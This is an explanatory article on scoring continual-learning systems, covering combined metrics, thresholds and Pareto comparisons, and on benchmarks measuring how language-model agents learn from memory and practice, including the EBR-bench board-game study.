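harmonic mean = 2 × P × S / (P + S)

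If plasticity is 0.1 and stability is 0.9, the ordinary average is 0.5 but the harmonic mean is only 0.18. Under the harmonic mean, a system can't make up for a near-total failure on one measure with an excellent result on the other.

Joshi, Chowdhury and Uysal (2025), in *SWE-Bench-CL*, propose this score for coding agents. They define plasticity as LA, and stability as 1 minus average forgetting. They also add a setting, β, that favours plasticity when it is below 1 and stability when it is above 1:

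score = (1 + β²) × P × S / (β² × P + S)

The rigid and forgetful learners, which tie on ACC, get different scores:

| Learner | P | S | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Forgetful | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.73 |

The rigid learner scores higher when β is 1, but the forgetful one scores higher when β is 0.5, so leaving β at 1 is also a choice of weights.

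Joshi and colleagues then add this score to ACC and to weighted terms for forgetting, forward transfer, backward transfer and learning speed. They suggest a larger forgetting penalty for safety-critical code. But forgetting already affects ACC, backward transfer and the stability half of the harmonic mean, so with its own term it enters the total four times. Anyone setting the penalty would need to allow for this overlap.

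Real systems can also tie on the harmonic mean for opposite reasons. Vahedifar, Bozorgtabar and Zhang (2026), in *Learning with Unlearning*, use a version in which stability is 1 plus BWT. Plasticity is the share of the possible improvement that a system achieves on each new task, so a rise from 50% to 90% counts as 0.8. They compared their method, LwU, with SNV, which protects the neurons that matter most for old tasks. In a test on CIFAR-100 where the system had to choose among all classes, the results were:

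| Method | ACC | BWT | Stability | Plasticity (implied) | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNV | 34.3 | −24.2 | 75.8 | about 49 | 59.21 |
| LwU | 33.2 | −52.4 | 47.7 | about 78 | 59.18 |

LwU lost more than twice as much accuracy on old tasks as SNV but learned new tasks much better, a difference that neither ACC nor the harmonic mean shows.

### Scoring the worst class

For some uses, an average is the wrong starting point. Suppose a factory's inspection system recognises nine kinds of defect 95% of the time and a tenth kind 5% of the time. Its average accuracy is 86%, but it misses almost every example of the tenth defect. Konaté, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Toward industrial use of continual learning*, some of whom work for the tyre maker Michelin, therefore propose Minimum Incremental Class Accuracy:

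MICA = lowest accuracy on any class learned so far

They calculate MICA after each task, then combine the results into a score called WAMICA:

WAMICA = average MICA × [1 − (highest MICA − lowest MICA)]

They compared DER and the much simpler GDumb with Weight Align, which corrects a bias in the network's final layer. Each method could store 20 pictures per class. The table gives percentages:

| Method | Average accuracy, CIFAR-10 | WAMICA, CIFAR-10 | Average accuracy, CIFAR-100 | WAMICA, CIFAR-100 |
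|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDumb | 46.1 | 17.4 | 32.7 | 6.5 |
| DER | 67.3 | 3.0 | 66.8 | 6.3 |
| Weight Align | 73.4 | 6.5 | 60.7 | 6.9 |

On CIFAR-10, GDumb has the lowest average accuracy but by far the highest WAMICA. Konaté and colleagues call it the best method on both datasets, but Weight Align is slightly ahead in their CIFAR-100 results.

Unlike MICA, WAMICA can give the worse of two systems the higher score, so it isn't safe for choosing between them. Suppose one system's MICA is 80%, 60% and 40% after three successive tasks, and another's is 40% each time. The first is never worse than the second, yet its WAMICA is 36% and the second's is 40%, because the formula penalises any change in MICA.

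MICA is sensitive to chance, especially when there are many classes. CIFAR-100 has 100 test pictures per class. If a system's true accuracy were 60% on all 100 classes, its lowest measured class accuracy would typically be about 48%. MICA also does not measure efficiency, as Konaté and colleagues acknowledge, and a low value could come from forgetting a class or from never learning it. They suggest a separate MICA for old classes to help distinguish the two causes.

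### Requiring a pass on every measure

Another way to stop strengths from hiding weaknesses is to set a minimum for each measure, as Baker and colleagues did in the DARPA programme. This suits requirements that nobody would trade away. But minimums don't rank the systems that pass, and they treat a near miss like a complete failure.

Random variation also makes it hard to pass on every measure. If a good system has a 90% chance of passing on each of five measures, and the results are independent, it has only a 59% chance of passing on all five.

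Minimum scores can narrow the choice of method. Suppose someone choosing among the five methods in Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues' paper requires at least 0.5 for accuracy, 0.95 for remembering and 0.9 for stored samples. Fine-tuning fails the first two requirements and retraining fails the third. That leaves LwF, EWC and SI, and the person can choose among them on accuracy, model size and computation.

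### Ruling out only the systems that are clearly worse

Evaluators can sometimes compare systems without weighting the measures. One system dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The systems that no other system dominates form the Pareto frontier. *Normative Loss Landscape Navigation* (2026) defines this frontier using forgetting and intransigence.

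*Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) compares three ways of updating a model: changing all its weights, training a small set of added weights, and changing only the memory entries that the new data uses unusually often. The researchers varied the main settings of each method and plotted learning against forgetting. Changing only the selected memory entries produced more learning and less forgetting than either of the other methods, so it would rank first in a combined score regardless of how much importance the score gave each measure.

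Often there is no such winner. None of Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues' five methods dominates another, so all five stay in the set. Fine-tuning stays only because it scores slightly higher than LwF on computation (0.449 against 0.443). Evaluators could ignore differences too small to matter, but the more measures they use, the more likely every system is to be best at something.

A weighted sum can also fail to rank an undominated system first, whatever the weights. Among the five methods, this is true of SI. Its only advantage over EWC is that it uses slightly less computation, and any weights that put SI ahead of EWC put LwF ahead of both, because LwF uses much less. SI might still be the right choice for someone who needs an accuracy of at least 0.55 and wants to use as little computation as possible.

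*An Attention-based Feature Memory Design for Energy-Efficient Continual Learning* (2025) combines accuracy and energy use into one score by measuring each system's distance from an ideal combination of the two. The result depends on how evaluators scale them. Suppose system A has 90% accuracy and uses 10 units of energy, while system B has 80% accuracy and uses 5. If evaluators divide energy by the highest figure in the comparison, B is closer to an ideal of 100% accuracy and zero energy use. Adding a third system that uses 100 units makes A closer, although neither A nor B has changed.

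Developers can also postpone the choice of weights. *Pareto Continual Learning* (2025) describes a method that learns a range of compromises between stability and plasticity instead of one. In a test on CIFAR-10, the method reached 59.95% accuracy, compared with 46.30% for standard replay with nearly the same training time. Whoever uses the system still has to choose a compromise, but can change it as circumstances change.

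### Publishing a profile

In *CLEVA-Compass*, Mundt, Lang and colleagues (2021) argue that no fixed list of requirements can suit every application, and they propose a two-part chart instead. A star plot in the middle shows how researchers set up a test, for example whether the system had stored examples, marked task boundaries or unfamiliar kinds of input. A ring around it shows which of 15 details and measures the researchers reported, including task order, stored data, memory, computing time, forgetting and both kinds of transfer.

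The chart can show that a comparison is unfair. Mundt and colleagues filled it in for five methods, whose developers had all tested them on similar image collections. One, FedWeIT, focuses on limiting communication and memory use when learning is spread across many devices. Another, OSAKA, learns online and may encounter unknown classes. Ranking the methods by forgetting alone would ignore these differences.

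A full star plot doesn't mean that a method is best, and Mundt and colleagues warn against using the chart to make such claims. The ring shows whether researchers reported a measure, not how well the system did on it. It also has no separate entry for plasticity, although scores for individual tasks can provide that information. Readers therefore still need the results alongside the compass.

Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues plot the results on a spider chart, which has one axis per criterion, and treat a larger area as better. But the area depends on the order of the axes. With the axes in the column order of their results table, fine-tuning covers about 20% more area than retraining. If the order is accuracy, remembering, model size, computation, stored samples, positive backward transfer and forward transfer, retraining covers about 11% more.

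### When a single score is defensible

A single score is defensible for a particular decision if the people making the decision know what each criterion is worth to them. A company might, for example, put a price on storage, computation and its system's mistakes, then add up the costs. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues similarly call their score optional and consider it most meaningful when the weights are clear from the application or a research community has agreed on them. Requirements that can't be traded off against other criteria, such as a minimum accuracy on a dangerous disease, should be thresholds that a system must meet before anyone calculates its score.

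A score is much weaker evidence that one method is better in general, since other users may need different weights. Researchers should also fix the weights before they see the results. Otherwise, a developer of EWC could rank it first among the five methods by splitting the weight equally between accuracy and stored samples. EWC would then score 0.797, ahead of SI at 0.790 and LwF at 0.764.

Anyone who publishes a combined score should also publish the weights, the formula that puts each measure on a common scale, and every measure before weighting. For stability and plasticity, the accuracy matrix is best because readers can use it to calculate whichever measures they prefer. Efficiency measures should be in ordinary units such as megabytes and hours.

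Readers also need to know how much the results vary. *From a Prompt to Repertoires* calculates final performance, plasticity and stability for each run, then reports each measure's average and standard deviation. It compares scores before and after learning within the same run, so differences between runs don't obscure the change. Researchers can likewise calculate a combined score for each run before averaging.

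Finally, they should recalculate the ranking with other weights users might reasonably choose. If the same system stays first, the choice of weights matters little. If a different system comes first, no system is best overall, and users need the separate measures to find the one that suits them.

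## Does the case hold for language-model agents that learn from experience?

Many current AI systems are agents, in which a language model works through a task in steps and uses tools such as a web browser or a command line. An agent can learn without any change to the model's weights by saving notes, a record of what it tried or a small program from each task and using them again later. The case for several measures holds for these agents too, because an agent can learn quickly and retain little, or do both well but inefficiently. Evaluators also need to compare the agent's performance with and without its saved material, which mattered less for older systems, because a strong language model may do well on a task without having learned anything from earlier ones.

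### Learning without changing the weights

Some language-model agents learn from experience by saving notes to an external memory while their weights stay fixed. These agents can still retrieve the wrong note, rely on one that is out of date, or run out of time to read their notes, even though adding a note doesn't erase the old ones and so seems to prevent catastrophic forgetting.

Language-model agents have the same problems. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so an agent with a large memory has to choose what to retrieve. Hu, Long and Wang (2026) tested agents on sequences of tasks in two simulated worlds, including ALFWorld, a household that agents explore through text. They found that old and new experiences compete for retrieval, which moves the conflict between stability and plasticity from the model's weights to the agent's memory. The survey *Always-On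 Agents* (2026) also describes this as an external form of the same trade-off.

A lesson that helps an agent with one kind of task can hurt its performance on another. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) tested this with an agent that repairs code. With one shared memory for every task, the agent did slightly worse than an agent that never updated its memory. When it retrieved only lessons from the same family of tasks, its average performance was 0.055 higher than the agent without updates achieved.

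### Measuring the gain from experience

A network that starts with random weights has to learn whatever it later gets right. A language model has already learned a great deal before the test begins, so a high score could reflect that earlier training. Evaluators can separate the two by running the same agent with and without its accumulated experience. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, call the difference gain:

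gain = score with experience − score without experience

To compare tasks with different scales, they divide the gain by the room for improvement:

normalised gain = (average score with experience − average score without) / (maximum score − average score without)

Suppose experience raises a strong agent's score from 0.88 to 0.90 and a weaker agent's from 0.40 to 0.60. The strong agent is still much better, but its normalised gain is only 0.17, while the weaker agent's is 0.33. The measure also becomes unstable near the maximum score, where a rise from 0.98 to 0.99 gives a normalised gain of 0.50.

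The benchmark covers six domains, including software engineering and forecasting disease outbreaks. Each task is a sequence of problems that share patterns the agent has to discover. In one task, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with obscure table names and inconsistent price formats. It can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its score is the share of those queries it doesn't use. Halfway through, a migration renames tables and reformats columns, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong. Asawa and colleagues found that agents often persisted in early mistakes even after feedback that their answers were incorrect.

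They compared several kinds of memory. The simplest keeps the full history of the agent's work in the text the model reads. With a notepad, the model maintains its own notes. Mem0 extracts memories automatically and retrieves the most relevant ones, and ACE maintains a playbook of lessons. These are some of the results:

| Memory | Model | Normalised score (%) | Normalised gain (%) | Cost per run |
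|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.3 | 25.4 | $30.40 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.5 | 18.2 | $31.50 |
| Full history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1 | 20.1 | $18.40 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 15.1 | 20.2 | $18.30 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 8.0 | 7.8 | $14.30 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 4.6 | 8.6 | $62.80 |
| Full history | Gemini 3.1 Pro | −5.6 | 6.2 | $15.20 |
| Notepad | Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.2 | 9.4 | $13.30 |

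A normalised score of 0 means that an agent did as well as GPT-5.4 with no memory. A larger gain from experience does not always mean a higher score. With a notepad, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained more than twice as much from experience as GPT-5.4 did, but its score was no higher. A higher cost does not always mean a larger gain either, since ACE was the most expensive system and had one of the smallest gains.

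Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history works better than dedicated memory systems. Their table supports this for ACE and for the notepad with two of the three models. But Mem0 matched the full history on gain with GPT-5.4, and the notepad slightly outperformed it on both measures with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The full history also gets longer with every task. In *Grounding Agent Memory* (2026), an indexed memory raised an agent's pass rate from 39% to 70% on a task from the same benchmark with changing conditions. The agent used 5.42 million input tokens with the full history and 2.13 million with the indexed memory. The paper's cost figures for another benchmark leave out the work of curating the memory, which a full account of efficiency should include.

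Gain also has a weakness, because it can be large when the agent without memory fails. In the database task, the score without memory often dropped to zero, while the score with memory stayed above a minimum level. So much of the gain came from avoiding failures, and there was little sign that the agent kept improving.

Asawa and colleagues also split gain into stability and plasticity. They measure stability on the first problem after conditions change, and plasticity on the problems that follow, after the agent has had feedback on the new conditions. ACE showed almost no stability, even though its overall gain was positive.

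"Stability" here measures whether old knowledge helps under new conditions, which is closer to forward transfer than to the usual meaning of the term. Measuring it doesn't require a return to the old conditions. Retention does affect the overall score on some tasks. In one, the agent maps radio channels over 90 scans and loses marks if it removes a channel from its map when the channel has only gone silent.

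### Controlling how tasks are related

If an agent gains little from experience, it could be because it learns badly or because earlier tasks contained little that was useful for later ones. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by building two kinds of task sequence. Later tasks in a compositional stream can reuse solutions, evidence or procedures from earlier ones, while in a naive stream such reuse is not guaranteed.

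They tested several memory designs on coding, online research and language reasoning. One was their own MemProbe, which stores past interactions, insights and skills but filters out unreliable ones. Wizwand's leaderboard *Code Generation on CodeEval-Pro BigCodeBench-Lite-Pro and HumanEval-Pro (1st Pass)* lists results for coding. An agent with no memory scored 44.8% on both the compositional and naive streams. On the compositional stream, MemProbe reached 66.7%, while another design, DC-RS, reached only 48.6%. On the naive stream, the best memory design scored 44.5%, slightly below the agent without memory. Someone who used only the naive stream might have concluded that memory was useless, or that all the designs were equally good.

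Three separate tests measure plasticity, stability and generalisation. Agents work through the stream once, repeat it, and then attempt held-out tasks that were not in it. The best coding score on a second pass was 64.6%, slightly below the best first-pass score, so repeating the problems brought no obvious benefit. On held-out problems, the best score was 71.7% after the compositional stream and 70.8% after the naive one, so practice on related problems evidently made little difference to performance on unfamiliar ones. Shu and colleagues found that memory sometimes made agents worse on naive streams and held-out tasks.

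Task order also affects performance. *LifeMem* (2026) reports that the same memory method scored 44.1 when similar tasks were grouped together and 39.6 when the order was random. Saving new records in batches of five recovered 45% of the difference. *EvoLink-Bench* (2026) controls the number and kind of tasks between practice and a later test. This can distinguish an agent that remembers a lesson from one that only reuses what it has just seen.

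### Gains that hide forgetting

*Is One Score Enough?* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the argument for several measures to agent memory. The researchers measure accuracy during a sequence of tasks, accuracy on unseen tasks, backward transfer, forgetting, and the tokens and time used. They measure backward transfer by giving the agent an old problem again with its later memory, because the weights never change.

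Accuracy during the sequence can be a misleading measure of what an agent has learned. On APIBench, a test of choosing software tools, a memory method called G-Memory raised the accuracy of the small model Qwen3-8B from 64.5% to 80.8% during the sequence. On unseen problems of the same kind, the model scored 67.5% with G-Memory and 67.8% with no memory. Seven of the eight memory methods scored below the no-memory model on these problems.

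Gains from extra attempts can also look like learning. The most accurate method, ExpeL-MT, can try a task several times. In ALFWorld, it raised accuracy from 52.9% to 79.3%, but a version limited to one attempt reached only 59.3%. About three-quarters of the apparent benefit of memory therefore depended on the extra attempts. To isolate the effect of learning, evaluators would have to give the agent without memory the same number of attempts.

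Dong and colleagues find that forgetting generally increases as more memory updates follow a task. Part of the increase could come from chance, because their measure compares an agent's best result so far with its current one. If an agent never changes and has a 50% chance of solving a problem at every test, its expected forgetting rises from 25 points with two tests to 47 with five, because it is more likely to have succeeded at least once. Its expected backward transfer is zero in both cases. Repeating each test and reporting both measures would therefore help to separate forgetting from chance.

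Better accuracy also doesn't explain the differences in token use. ExpeL-MT used 7.4 times as many tokens as the model with no memory, while DC-RS used about 36 times as many and performed similarly to methods that used far fewer tokens.

### Updating the software around the model

Memory is only one part of an agent's harness, the software around the model. A harness also contains prompts, tools and rules for choosing between them, and changing any of these can break something that used to work. Kang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Continual Learning*, call this harness-level forgetting. Their system proposes a change to the harness after it has worked on a task, then accepts the change only if it passes three checks:

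1. It improves performance on the current task by a required amount.
2. It breaks no more than a set number of old examples that the agent could already solve.
3. The new harness and its outputs are still valid.

Kang and colleagues tested two settings of this rule. Stability-HCL allows no losses on the old examples, while Plasticity-HCL ignores such losses. Both still have to improve on the current task, so Stability-HCL can't succeed just by rejecting every change. These are the final scores and average forgetting, in percentage points:

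| Test | Score without updates | Stability-HCL: score | Stability-HCL: forgetting | Plasticity-HCL: score | Plasticity-HCL: forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 47.1 | 61.7 | 2.6 | 63.0 | 10.9 |
| Text questions | 63.7 | 70.7 | 0.3 | 76.1 | 0.4 |
| Images | 46.8 | 68.9 | 0.2 | 68.0 | 0.8 |

The two settings almost tie in ALFWorld, although Plasticity-HCL forgot about four times as much. Adding back the forgotten points gives each version's average best score across the six kinds of task, which is about 64 for Stability-HCL and 72 for Plasticity-HCL. The more flexible agent therefore learned much more but then lost nearly all of its advantage. The tie resembles the one between the rigid and forgetful learners, even though the model's weights never changed.

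The other tests don't show the same trade-off. Removing the limit on losses greatly improved results on text questions with almost no extra forgetting, but on images it made both results and forgetting slightly worse. In another text-question test with a different model, allowing each update to break one old example raised the final score from 61.3% to 63.5%, while removing the limit lowered the score to 60.1%.

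Small differences in ALFWorld scores need caution, because the published percentages imply only 17 test episodes for one kind of task. A single extra success there would raise the final average by about one point. Kang and colleagues also say that the best rival method scored 55.6%, but their table lists MemRL at 60.7%, which reduces Plasticity-HCL's lead from 7.4 points to 2.3.

Checking old examples takes more work as tasks accumulate. In the further test on text questions, each earlier task supplied 80 examples, so a proposed change needed 240 checks by the fourth task and, at the same rate, would need 7,920 by the hundredth. Total work would grow with the square of the number of tasks, as it did for the learner that retrained on everything. Kang and colleagues measured running time in one experiment, where a larger model wrote the updates and a smaller one carried out the tasks. Accuracy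 rose from 35.1% to 45.8% with no increase in time per question, but that time excludes writing and testing the updates.

### Learning a board game through practice

In July 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI launched EBR-bench, which tests whether models get better with practice at *Earthborne Rangers*, an obscure board game. Models played the same part of the game 10 or 30 times, could take notes, and knew that only the last fifth of their games would count. The first results, described in Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), show that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not improve and completed far fewer objectives than an expert, who completed 20 out of 21.

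Epoch AI looked for the causes by measuring more than the final score. The models tried few different decks of cards, although the choice of deck can double the maximum score. They also used good advice poorly. When Epoch AI gave them an expert's strategy guide, they achieved only 2 to 3.5 more objectives. Learning through notes requires an agent both to write useful notes and to act on them, and the guide tested the second ability separately. (A more detailed guide later had a larger effect.)

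Initially, Epoch AI looked for learning in the trend across repeated games. It then added a gain measure, described in Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*:

learning score = best of the last two games in a run of ten − best of two games in a run of only two

During the short run, agents have the information that they must score well immediately. They can still learn something in the first game and use it in the second, so the measure may slightly understate the total effect of practice.

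The launch result no longer holds for newer models. By October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives from the longer run in one experimental setting, and other leading models had gained two or three. In a later Epoch AI analysis, *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou identifies Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten games.

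The comparison with humans is less exact. Epoch AI recruited 15 people, 13 of whom stayed in the study, and measured their learning as the difference between their first two games and their final scored games. People knew that the early games wouldn't count, so they might have explored more and scored lower in them, which would inflate their learning scores. Epoch AI considered this but saw no one treat those games as throwaways.

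A high score also doesn't show how broadly a model has learned. GPT-6 Astra scored much higher than earlier models by exploiting one card that lets players avoid much of the game's difficulty. The best human player did the same. Epoch AI then banned the card because it wanted to measure learning of the whole game. Finding the card's best use through practice would still count as learning, but it might not help with anything else.

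Technical settings can matter as much as practice. When a model's history gets too long, the system replaces it with a summary. Changing the length that triggers this altered GPT-5.5's score by 13 percentage points, or nearly three objectives. Generality Labs argued in an outside audit that the setup might prevent models from showing how well they can learn. Epoch AI accepted that the setup probably doesn't measure the upper limit of that ability, but chose to test models with little extra help.

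### What the benchmarks cover

These benchmarks all measure some form of new learning, but they differ widely on retention and cost:

| Source | New learning | Retention | Cost | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asawa and colleagues | Gain over the same agent without experience | Partly, through gain after conditions change | Dollars per run | No separate test of old conditions |
| Shu and colleagues | First pass through related tasks | Second pass | Not among the main measures | What each improvement costs |
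| Dong and colleagues | Accuracy during the sequence and on unseen tasks | Backward transfer and forgetting | Tokens and running time | Separating forgetting from chance |
| Kang and colleagues | Final score compared with an agent without updates | Average forgetting | Running time in one experiment | Full cost of writing and checking updates |
| Epoch AI | Learning score over repeated games | None | No separate score | Whether practice harms other skills |

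Dollar cost and token count don't measure how much experience an agent needs. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares GPT-6 Astra's action count in unfamiliar environments to a human baseline.

Even the tests of retention mostly measure skills that an agent acquired during the test. But a language model starts with many abilities, and bad notes could interfere with them. *MemDev-Bench* (2026) checks for this in coding agents. It selected 133 tasks that an agent had failed in at least two runs, to see whether memory helped, and 50 of the 211 tasks that the agent had solved in at least two runs, to see whether memory did any harm.

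Such a test needs new runs without memory for comparison, because chance alone can make a memory look helpful or harmful. An agent with a 50% chance of solving a task may fail several times and then succeed when evaluators add a useless memory. It may also succeed several times and then fail when they add a harmless one.
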